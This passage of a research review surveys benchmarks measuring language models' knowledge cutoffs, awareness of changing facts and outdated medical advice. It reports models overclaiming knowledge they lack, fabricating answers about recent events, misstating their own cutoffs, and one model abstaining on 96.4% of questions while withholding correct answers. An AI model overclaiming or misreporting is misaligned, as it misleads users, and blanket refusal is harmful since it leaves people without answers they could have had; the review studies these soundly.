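| GPT-4o | 20% | 29% | 50% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 52% | 43% | 22% |

On these figures, only GPT-5 clearly claims to know less than it remembers. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claim about as much as they remember, and Llama claims more than twice what it remembers. The correction is rough, because a model may half-remember a figure and rule out two of the options. A model can also claim to know the right number of facts but be wrong about which ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 65% of the facts it claimed to know and 48% of the others, so its claims are a poor guide to any single answer. GPT-4o's claims are a much better guide, with 83% and 34%.

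GPT-5's remaining gap may reflect a strict standard for "I know". The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed knowledge only 5% of the time. For Federal Reserve decisions, which have only three possible outcomes, the rate of claimed knowledge was much closer to accuracy in all four models. A person who follows a company's shares might sincerely say they don't know the closing price on some day in 2021 and still recognise it among four options. If GPT-5 reserves "I know" for answers that are about 95% certain, being right on 61% of the rest is not an error. Testing this would require asking the model for a probability, which FinDendro does not do.

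Some models' standards for claiming knowledge also change with the prompt. When the prompt changed from "recall" to "predict", GPT-4o's claims of knowing rose from 20% to 33% and Llama's from 48% to 63%, although the facts were the same.

Newer models can be even more reluctant to answer. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was right on 53.8% when it had to choose one of four answers. When the researchers added "I don't know" as an option, for use only when the model had too little information to choose, Astra chose it 96.4% of the time. It was right on 98.4% of the few questions it still answered. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained less, on 63.7%, and was right on only 52.2% of the questions it answered. Astra's answers were more trustworthy than Terra's, but it withheld many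 correct answers it could have given.

To spot outdated knowledge, a model mainly needs to stop claiming knowledge where its knowledge ends. GPT-5 does this well, despite the title of the FinDendro paper. Its measured and claimed cutoffs both fall in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024, and it disclaimed knowledge of essentially all 231 controlled facts from later months. GPT-4o disclaimed 97% of the facts from after its own measured cutoff, DeepSeek-V3.2 96% and Llama 78%. The format makes this fairly easy, though. Every question names its month, so a model only has to compare that month with a date it has learnt, whereas a user asking which senator to write to gives no such date.

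The researchers ran each prompt only once. This hardly affects the overall accuracy, which covers 1,340 facts and has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The measured cutoffs are less certain, because each two-quarter average uses about 60 controlled facts and has a margin of about 13 points. When the researchers lowered the thresholds, the gap between GPT-4o's measured and claimed cutoffs grew from one quarter to six.

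### Finding a cutoff from dated events

The idea that a model's real cutoff may differ from the stated one predates FinDendro. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured models' perplexity on each version. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method correctly identified March 2020. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from 2019.

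The researchers traced such mismatches to the training data. New crawls of the web pick up many old pages, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss near-copies, so old versions of an article can outnumber the latest one. Adding recent text to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee up-to-date answers. Their method requires the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which researchers often cannot get for commercial models.

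LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues released in November 2025, needs only the model's answers. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713 that they judged unanswerable before the event. They accepted a question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death but rejected one about the date of Rosh Hashanah. They instruct each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

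If the scores run in order of event date, they should stay fairly level and then drop at the cutoff. An algorithm called PELT locates the drop. It chooses the number and position of the breakpoints so as to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} \text{cost}(\text{segment}_j) + \beta m$$

where *m* is the number of breakpoints, the cost of a segment is low when its scores lie close to their own average, and *β* is a penalty for each breakpoint. The algorithm adds a breakpoint only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. Because nobody fixes *m* in advance, one model can have several partial cutoffs.

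Claude Sonnet 4's scores drop at two points, February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score was 1.25 before the first drop, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but doesn't show that the model's knowledge of the two preceding years is patchier. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training text may have ended in early 2023 and that later training added a smaller selection of newer text.

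That may be right, but at least a dozen of the 35 models, from nine different developers, have a breakpoint in February 2023. It seems unlikely that nine developers finished a training phase in the same month. They may have used a common source of web text that ends around then, or the benchmark's questions may become more obscure from that point. Grok 4's average score stayed near 1.7 until November 2024, which is evidence against the second explanation.

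### Four dates for one family of models

FinDendro found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but the model went on claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023. It apparently lacked the knowledge it claimed for those nearly two years. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023.

On LLMLagBench, by contrast, the same model averaged 1.41 out of 2 on news events up to February 2023 and kept some knowledge until September 2023. It clearly learnt a lot about 2021 and 2022, and its claims about economic facts stop roughly when its knowledge of the news first declines. But it lacks exact figures. Over the whole period, it was right on only 32% of the economic series, barely above chance.

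FinDendro's sampling may also have made the measured cutoff too early. Federal Reserve decisions make up 25% of the facts before 2021 but only 6% from 2021 on, when the researchers sampled the other series more densely. If Llama is better at those three-way decisions than at exact figures, as seems likely, its average would have dropped in 2021 even if its knowledge had not declined. The paper describes no adjustment for this. Llama still overclaimed on the facts in the test, since it claimed to know 22% of those after mid-2021 while scoring close to chance. But "seven quarters" is probably too precise, and it should not be read as a gap in the model's knowledge of the world.

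*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gives a fourth date, December 2023, for the closely related Llama 3.1 70B, which exactly matches the stated cutoff. Jia asked each model 20 times for each month's market outcome and took the last month for which it offered a remembered outcome in more than a tenth of the attempts. This method counts wrong memories as well as right ones, so the date is closer to a claimed cutoff than a measured one, although Jia excluded models whose recollections were no better than chance.

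The direction of the error also varies. Of the seven models in Jia's study with a stated cutoff, this method put the cutoff of five earlier than stated, by as much as eight months. Li and colleagues found the reverse for OpenAI's recent models in FinCutBench. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy reached its floor in June 2026, two months after its stated cutoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reached its floor four months after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommends the release date as the only safe upper limit.

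Part of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks define a cutoff. FinCutBench uses the month in which accuracy reaches its floor, while FinDendro uses the halfway point of the decline. Claude Haiku 5.5 began to decline in October 2025 and reached its floor in June 2026, so a halfway rule would put its cutoff at about February 2026. A measured cutoff is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the subject tested and the rule used.

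### Refusals and self-reported cutoffs

A model can score badly on recent events because it doesn't know the answers or because its developer trained it to decline such questions, so Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately. On questions about events after each model's last breakpoint, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99%, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% and Grok 4 refused 77%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused only 32% and Google's small Gemma 3 4B only 13%, although both scored close to zero on these questions and the prompt had told them to admit ignorance.

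The researchers conclude that smaller models are more likely to make up answers about recent events. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral 8B, another small model, refused 92% of questions after its breakpoint. It also refused 80% of all questions, so it barely distinguished what it knew from what it didn't.

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model directly for its cutoff. Of the 23 models in their table with a stated cutoff, six gave that month and the other 17 gave an earlier date. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, but its stated cutoff was August 2023. gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff and two years before the measured one.

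September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Training data contain plenty of text about older chatbots and almost none about the model being trained, so gpt-oss-120b was probably repeating a date from that text. Despite reporting this early cutoff, it attempted about two-thirds of the questions about events after September 2023, two years past the cutoff it reported.

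### Telling a model what day it is

FinDendro's third task tests whether an instruction can compensate for a model's limited knowledge of its own place in time. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut its claims of already knowing the outcome from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The same instruction cut GPT-4o's claims from 33% to 4% and Llama's from 63% to zero, again with almost no change in accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

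The drop in claims is not a sign of dishonesty, because nobody knew June's inflation rate on May 31, 2023, and a model that follows the instruction should answer that it doesn't know. The important result is the unchanged accuracy, which shows that the model still uses what it learnt about later months.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing nine models on several hundred forecasting questions. Models had much better Brier scores on questions settled before their cutoffs than on those settled afterwards. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. About 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it would not have exposed the rest of the gap.

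Better prompts help a model act as if its knowledge ended earlier. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, asked Llama-3.3-70B whether various historical events had ever happened, while telling it that its knowledge ended in or before the year of the event. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time. This rose to 90% when the model first had to restate its pretended cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates. But the test scores only the model's answers, and a model can answer correctly while later knowledge still affects its forecasts.

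In ordinary use a model has to do the reverse and treat the current date as later than its training data suggest. Developers often put today's date in the system prompt for this reason. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) examines how deep the effect of such a date goes. It measures a model's current year first by asking for it, and then by using verb tense. In the second method, the researchers give the model openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", and compare the probability of a past-tense verb such as "was" with that of a present or future one such as "is" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the model's implied current year.

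The implied year was a good estimate of when the training text ended. Across 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, it was off by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. The year a model gives when asked has a different origin. Before instruction training, the small open model OLMo2-1B gave years that varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterwards, it consistently gave 2023, the most common year in the instruction data. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those data, the model's answer became 2223.

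A date in the prompt changes the year a model states far more easily than the year its verb tenses imply. A version of OLMo2-1B trained with dates in its system prompt was tested with each year from 1900 to 2250 given as the current year. It stated the right year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%. Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, and its verb tenses matched in 53.3% of cases, the highest share of any model in the study. Qwen3.5-9B also always stated the right year, but its verb tenses matched in only 1.1%. Directly editing a model's parameters could shift either the stated or the implied year, but no single edit shifted both.

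The 1.7% success rate probably overstates the practical problem. Most of the target years were decades or centuries away from the training data, and only an exact match counted as a success. A deployed model usually has to account for a gap of a few months or years. OLMo2-1B's implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, but it did reach 2029 when the prompt said 2029. The experiments also don't show whether verb tense affects factual answers. A model could write "In 2025 there will be" and still infer from the date in its prompt that a minister who held office in its 2023 training data may have left.

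## Whether a model knows which answers change (EverGreenQA, EvolveBench and evolveQA)

Even with its cutoff and today's date, a model must still judge from the question whether the answer may have changed. If so, it has to look the answer up or give the newest one it has with a warning that it may be outdated.

Most benchmarks in this area test only whether a model knows the newest answer, which is a separate ability from recognising that an answer can change. They mostly cover models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a better guide to how hard the tasks are than to what the newest models can do.

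### Sorting questions into permanent and changeable

The most direct test is EverGreenQA, which Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* It has 4,757 factual questions, of which 1,270 are for testing. Most are questions that people had asked an AI chat assistant. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 1,449, and trained linguists checked them. The linguists also wrote the answers and labelled each question "evergreen" (permanent) or "mutable" (changeable). GPT-4.1 translated the questions from Russian into English, and from English into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese.

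"How old is Mike Tyson?" and "When is the next Olympics?" count as changeable, while a request to name the world's largest lakes counts as permanent. The linguists usually treated a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, which leads to some odd labels. The year of Vesuvius's last eruption is permanent even though the next eruption will change it, while the year of the last solar eclipse is changeable. The labels therefore reflect how often an answer has changed so far. This is sensible for most purposes, since few people need to re-check when Vesuvius last erupted.

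Two labels are too few to tell a model how much to doubt an answer, though. Suppose a model was 90% sure of an answer at its cutoff, and the answer has a fixed chance *h* of changing each year. After *t* years its confidence should be about

$$0.9 \times (1-h)^t$$

After two years, that is 88% if *h* is 1%, 58% if *h* is 20% and 8% if *h* is 70%. All three questions could be labelled "changeable", but only the last two need a search. Mike Tyson's age changes every year, but a model that knows his date of birth and today's date can calculate it without a search.

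Pletenev and colleagues gave 12 models a definition of the two classes and ten labelled examples, then asked them to classify the test questions. They scored the models by weighted F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's picks that are correct with the share of the class's questions that it finds. The weighted score averages the two F1 values in proportion to class size. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gets 0.637.

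| Model | Average over seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 (small trained classifier) | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.838 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.806 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.761 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.728 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.711 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Phi-3 medium (4k version) | 0.503 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 0.366 |

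The better models have a usable sense of which facts change, and they perform similarly across languages. Llama 3.1 70B's scores ranged from 0.829 in Arabic to 0.895 in French.

EG-E5, the researchers' own classifier, came first, but the comparison favours it. It was trained on 3,487 questions labelled by the same linguists, so it could learn conventions like the one behind the Vesuvius label, whereas the other models were given ten examples. That difference alone may explain its 0.03 lead over Llama. EG-E5 scored 0.848 on translated questions from FreshQA, but the researchers had used those questions to choose between versions of the classifier, and they report no scores for the other models there. It also made some basic mistakes, classifying "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as permanent and the area of Liechtenstein as changeable.

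Of these three benchmarks, only EverGreenQA directly tests whether a model knows that a fact changes. It tells the model to look for change, which users rarely do, so a model could classify every question correctly and still answer the same questions without warning that the answers may change.

### Uncertainty and the decision to search

Pletenev and colleagues also checked whether models are less certain about changeable questions when nobody mentions change. They took 200 questions of each kind and measured the uncertainty of 11 of the models by the perplexity and entropy of their answers. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The two measures correlated weakly with the human labels, between 0.17 and 0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

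The researchers see a slight trend towards stronger correlations in larger models, but the smaller of the two Llama models had the stronger correlation. Llama 3.1 70B was the best of the 12 models at classifying questions, yet its uncertainty had one of the weakest correlations, at about 0.2. Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than chance at classifying, but its correlation was 0.33. The ability to identify which answers change evidently does not make a model less certain of them.

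GPT-4o's web searches followed the labels much more closely. The researchers entered the same 400 questions in its web interface and recorded when it searched. Its decision to search had a correlation of at least 0.66 with both the human labels and EG-E5's predictions, but at most 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. If GPT-4o searched on half the questions, a correlation of 0.66 would mean its choice matched the label 83% of the time.

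This is encouraging, with two reservations. The uncertainty measures seem to come from the other models, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty might have predicted its searches better. The decision to search also may not come from GPT-4o's own judgment. OpenAI could have trained it to follow a search policy, or could run a separate program that decides, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The difference hardly matters to a user, at least when the question is as plain as those in EverGreenQA, unlike the senator request in *BlindToChange*.

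Knowing that a question's answer can change also doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will get it wrong. The researchers used EG-E5's estimate of how likely an answer was to stay the same to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer questions from six older datasets correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gets 0.5. EG-E5's estimate alone got between 0.47 and 0.52. This is unsurprising because at most 18% of the questions in any of the six datasets had answers that could change, and a model can be wrong for many other reasons. Adding the estimate to measures of uncertainty helped a little on some datasets, raising the best AUROC from 0.67 to 0.70 on one, but the best AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.59 on another.

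### Questions with a date attached

For *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) took changing facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations from Wikidata, a public database. They tested 15 models on five dimensions, each with two subtasks, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Phi-4 and various sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 (including 3.1 and 3.3), Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

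| Dimension | What the model has to do | Sample question | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Recall what was true at a date or over a period | Who was US president from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009? | 74% | 70% |
| Awareness | Answer correctly despite a passage about the wrong time | Who was US president on July 11, 2007? (with a passage on Donald Trump's 2024 election) | 60% | 61% |
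| Trustworthiness | Reply "Unknown" if the date has no answer | Who was US president on December 1, 1712? | 99% | 78% |
| Understanding | Interpret dates, and events that stand in for dates | Which team did Kobe Bryant play for when George W. Bush was president? | 77% | 72% |
| Reasoning | Put events in order and calculate with dates | Bush was president on July 11, 2007. Who held the post 2,130 days later? | 70% | 60% |

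The percentages are averages of the two subtasks. Zhu and colleagues report an overall average of 79.36% for GPT-4o, but that matches their results only if the date calculations, on which GPT-4o scored 44.7%, are left out. Including the date calculations lowers the average to 75.9%. Their abstract also gives Llama 3.1 70B's score on mismatched passages as 72.47%, but that is its overall average, and its score on those passages is about 61%.

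The awareness results vary widely between models. In one subtask, the model is given a question about the past and a passage that describes a later state of affairs. Adding the passage lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 72% to 57%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 67% to 61%, and Phi-4's from 48% to 10%. Phi-4 gave the answer in the passage 78% of the time. Dates in the passage help some models notice the mismatch. When the researchers removed the dates, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 40% of the time, up from 15%.

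In the other subtask, the question is about the present and the passage is out of date, which is closer to the problem of stale documents. Accuracy fell less here, from 71% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 51% to 43% for Phi-4. But "the present" is December 31, 2024, a year after Llama 3.1's stated cutoff. If an office changed hands during 2024, the best honest answer Llama 3.1 can give is the last holder it knows of, with a warning, and the exact-match score gives no credit for the warning.

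The test of invalid dates uses dates before the first record, such as 1712 for the US presidency, and dates in 2050. GPT-4o replied "Unknown" to 98% of the early dates and 99% of the late ones. Llama 3 8B did so for 62% and 2%, and Phi-4 for 22% and 96%. Dates in 2050 are easy because a model can reject them without knowing where its own knowledge ends. Dates a few months or years after the cutoff are harder, because the model has an answer that may still be right, but the benchmark includes no such dates among its invalid ones.

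EvolveBench tests whether a model knows which value was true at a given time, and whether a misplaced passage can mislead it. Because the dates in its questions show that time matters, it doesn't test whether the model would recognise that the answer to "Who runs Apple?" can change.

### Old and new versions in the same training data

*When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces evolveQA, which measures how often models give an outdated answer although their training data contain the newer one. The benchmark draws on three time-stamped collections: product announcements from Amazon's cloud business AWS, updates to Microsoft's cloud service Azure, and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. These subjects are less familiar than heads of state, which models tend to have memorised.

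The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to build the questions. Claude first picked out each document's main subjects, such as an AWS storage device, and its themes. A clustering program then grouped similar passages, and Claude identified the specific detail that each group described, such as the device's maximum capacity. Claude wrote a question about that detail and extracted an answer from each relevant document. Before creating the answer key for a given model, the researchers removed every document dated after that model's stated cutoff, and they kept only questions whose answer had changed before then. For example, the number of AWS regions, or data-centre locations, that support a search service called Kendra went from 4 to 5 to 7.

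Each model received between 717 and 922 questions, depending on its cutoff. For comparison, the researchers wrote about 1,000 to 1,200 questions on unchanging facts from the same three sources. The 12 models were four versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, four Llama models (3.1 8B, 3.3 70B, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick), GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and two sizes of Gemma 3.

Accuracy on open questions was lower for changing facts than for static ones in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and source. GPT-5-mini got 30% of the changing AWS facts right and 55% of the static ones. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest drop, from 61% on static facts to 29% on changing ones in the outbreak reports. On the changing AWS facts, 43% of GPT-5-mini's answers were outdated and another 27% were wrong in some other way, while 55% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were outdated.

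The models did much better when they could choose from a list, getting 53% to 76% of the questions right. When a model had given an outdated answer to the open question, it chose the current one from the list 32% to 45% of the time. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the newer fact is often in the model's memory, but the model recalls the older one when it has no options to choose from. That is plausible, but some of those choices must be lucky guesses, which weakens the evidence. If the lists have the usual four options, blind guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

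Telling the models the current date generally made no difference. That makes sense here, because knowing the date doesn't help a model work out which of two remembered figures is newer. Naming the exact product and detail in question helped more, by up to 11 percentage points.

Some of the "outdated" answers may still be true, because the benchmark mixes facts that replace earlier ones, like the number of regions, with facts that only add to them. For instance, Kendra gained new ways to check users' access rights while the old ways remained valid. This doesn't explain the poor results, though, since GPT-5-mini's accuracy on open AWS questions was even lower, at 21%, for the facts that replace earlier ones.

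The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The researchers built the static set by removing the themes with the most changes, so the two sets differ in subject as well as in whether the facts change. The newest version of a fact may also date from just before the cutoff, a period for which there is less training data. When the researchers checked 100 questions themselves, 94% concerned something that had changed, but only 80% met all three of their standards for a good question.

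evolveQA tests only whether a model gives the latest value that its training data contained. A model that answered "seven regions when my data end, but check, because AWS keeps adding them" would score the same as one that just said "seven".

### Medical advice that has changed

Medicine is a harder case because a reader may not suspect that the answer to a treatment question depends on when it is asked. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) draws its questions from the reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that pools the available studies on a medical question and updates its conclusions as evidence accumulates. The MedRevQA dataset was made by using GPT-4o-mini to turn 16,501 review abstracts into questions, each with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. MedChangeQA contains the 512 questions whose verdict changed in a later review, and two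 annotators checked its labels by hand. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only slightly.

The eight models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 24B, Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 13B and two models with extra medical training, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral. On MedChangeQA, they gave the outdated verdict between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. Vladika and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the models consistently rely on outdated knowledge.

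Random guessing among the three verdicts, though, would produce the outdated one 33% of the time. On 512 questions, chance could shift that rate by about four points, so only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral are clearly above it. Even their results could reflect caution, because "not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 of the 512 questions. A model that always gave this reply would appear to hold outdated beliefs on 46% of them. The models' written explanations are better evidence of outdated beliefs, because they often referred to reviews that were many years old.

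MedRevQA also shows a broader and more convincing pattern: the average score of five models was lower on questions from every year after 2016 than on questions from any earlier year, although their training data ran into 2023. In OLMo 2's training data, which are public, the researchers found that the titles of older reviews appeared far more often. Newer medical findings therefore seem to be weakly represented in a model, even when they were published years before its cutoff.

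*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, uses treatment guidelines that professional societies have revised. Each of the 721 questions offers the current recommendation, an older one, two that appear in neither guideline, and "I don't know". Accuracy was steadily lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Newer guidelines may also require finer distinctions, which could explain some of the decline, but two independent sets of medical questions now show the same pattern.

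They tested 14 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and ten smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. Three of the results show what a single accuracy figure conceals:

| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither | "I don't know" | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
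| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |

GPT-4o's accuracy is far below GPT-5's, but it gave half as many outdated recommendations. When it chose a recommendation, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Which model is better depends on how much harm an outdated recommendation does compared with no recommendation.

In evolveQA, by contrast, outdated answers usually outnumbered current ones. Question format probably explains most of the difference. TempoMed-Bench lists the current recommendation among the options, and the models in evolveQA were also right 53% to 76% of the time when they chose from a list. A patient who types an open question gets no list, so the lower figures from open questions may be closer to ordinary use.

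Guan and colleagues also asked what the older guidelines had recommended, naming the year. Accuracy on these questions was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on current guidelines. GPT-5 scored 38% on old guidelines and 80% on current ones, excluding invalid replies. A model that gives the newest recommendation whatever the year would mislead someone judging whether a doctor acted properly in 2015, though this would be harmless to most patients. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's scores to 52% on old guidelines and 85% on current ones, while another lowered its score on current ones to 77%.

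The most demanding part of the study tests whether a model knows when a recommendation changed. For every year from 2000 to 2026, the researchers asked each model whether it agreed with the old statement and with the new one, based on the latest guideline at that time. The answers should switch in the year of the revision. GPT-5 showed this pattern in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and the three smaller models never did. The percentages fit a sample of 55 cases, of which GPT-5 would have gotten two right.

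The 3.6% figure is too harsh because the marking is questionable. To be counted as correct, a model must agree with the old statement in every year before the revision, including years before the old guideline existed. If a society issued its first guideline in 2018 and revised it in 2024, a model that rejects the 2018 advice for the year 2003 has a good reason, but its answers would not count as correct. The models were still inconsistent, since their answers fluctuated from year to year.

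MedChangeQA tests whether a model knows the latest verdict. TempoMed-Bench tests whether a model knows the latest recommendation and, in its other parts, which recommendation applied at a given time. Neither medical benchmark tests whether a model would warn a patient that advice may have changed.

### When declining counts as the right answer

AbstentionBench does give models credit for a warning. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled it from 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. They count a reply as abstention if it refuses, expresses uncertainty or adds a caveat. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 32B and three sizes of Llama 3.1. A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

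To test for outdated knowledge, the researchers compared the FreshQA answer keys of October 28 and December 18, 2024. A model should abstain on questions whose answers changed between those dates and answer the rest. Models that gave more correct answers on FreshQA tended to abstain less often when they should have. The researchers take this as a sign that greater accuracy doesn't bring better judgement about when to abstain.

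The labels make that hard to establish, because they depend on which answers changed in a window of just over seven weeks. Joe Biden was president on both dates, so by this rule a model should name the president without hesitation, although the answer changed a month later. Nobody could tell from a question's wording whether its answer had changed in that window.

The rule also ignores differences between the models. The researchers chose the window to suit the model with the latest cutoff, but Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023. Britain changed its prime minister in July 2024, before the first of the two dates, so a question about the office would count as one that Llama 3.1 should answer. The benchmark would mark the model wrong for sensibly warning that its information might be out of date. EverGreenQA's labels would suit the purpose better because they depend on the kind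 of question, and a grader could combine them with the time since each model's cutoff.

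## Whether a stale answer can be told from a fabricated one (a study of changing office holders)

The tests so far mostly judge a model by what it writes. A model could also contain some sign that a fact has probably changed, even if that sign never affects its answer. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a sign in the numbers that six small models compute while producing an answer. It reports that these numbers can be used to identify which facts have changed since training, and that the usual measures of confidence cannot. The signal is probably real, but it looks more like a forecast of which posts tend to change holders than knowledge of any particular change. The method also isn't designed to separate stale answers from fabricated ones.

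### Five kinds of answer

The researchers took lists of office holders from Wikidata, which give the exact dates of each term. The dataset has 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts and covers four kinds of relation, including a country's head of government. Each question names a year. A question counts as changed for a given model if the person who held the post in that year took office after the model's cutoff. For Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is December 2023, a question about the British prime minister in 2025 counts as changed because Keir Starmer took office in July 2024. A question about the Indian prime minister in 2025 counts as unchanged because Narendra Modi has held the post since 2014.

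A program compares each answer with the list of holders and assigns it to a class. Here are the five main classes, applied to British prime ministers, with the number of answers from Llama 3.1 8B that fell into each:

| Class | Year in question | Answer | Reason | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | 2015 | David Cameron | He held the post that year | 538 |
| Anachronism | 2015 | Gordon Brown | Unchanged question, but he left in 2010 | 335 |
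| Stale recall | 2025 | Boris Johnson | Changed question, and he had left before the cutoff | 76 |
| Obsolete-current | 2025 | Rishi Sunak | Changed question, and he was in office at the cutoff | 81 |
| Confabulation | 2025 | Jeremy Hunt | He never held the post | 332 |

The class names are confusing. "Rishi Sunak" is the stale answer here, since it was correct at the model's cutoff. "Boris Johnson" was already wrong by then, because he had left office more than a year earlier. Yet the paper's main findings about "stale" answers concern the stale-recall class, which contains answers like "Boris Johnson". That class is also small, with between 18 and 190 answers per model.

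Llama 3.1 also gave 2,059 wrong answers to unchanged questions. The paper uses these answers for training but does not analyse them separately. Llama 3.1 got only 18% of the unchanged questions right, and the six models ranged from 8% to 24%. The models evidently knew little about most of the posts in the dataset, which affects nearly every result in the paper.

### What the probes found

While a model processes a question, each of its layers turns the text so far into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small separate program that multiplies each number *h* in the list by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

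$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

Researchers fit the probe's weights and the constant *b* to labelled examples, much as a spam filter learns how much each word in an email should count. They do not change the language model. If the probe then does well on examples not used for fitting, the hidden states must contain something that correlates with the label, though it may not be what the researchers had in mind.

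Elbadry and colleagues trained probes to distinguish changed questions from unchanged ones. They put all questions about the same fact in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not succeed by memorising facts.

A probe could succeed by using the year, though. If a model was trained on data up to 2023, the answer to a question about 2025 may well have changed since training, which is impossible for a question about 2015. Hidden states probably make this shortcut easy. In the small open model OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction (a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state) that determines whether a year calls for the past tense. Swapping its value between two prompts switched the tense of the model's next verb. To block the shortcut, Elbadry and colleagues also scored their probes on just the questions about years at least one year after the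 cutoff. The table gives the AUROC before and after this control, and the last column gives the result for token entropy, a standard measure of a model's uncertainty.

| Model | Cutoff used | Probe, all years | Probe, later years only | Token entropy, later years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
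| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
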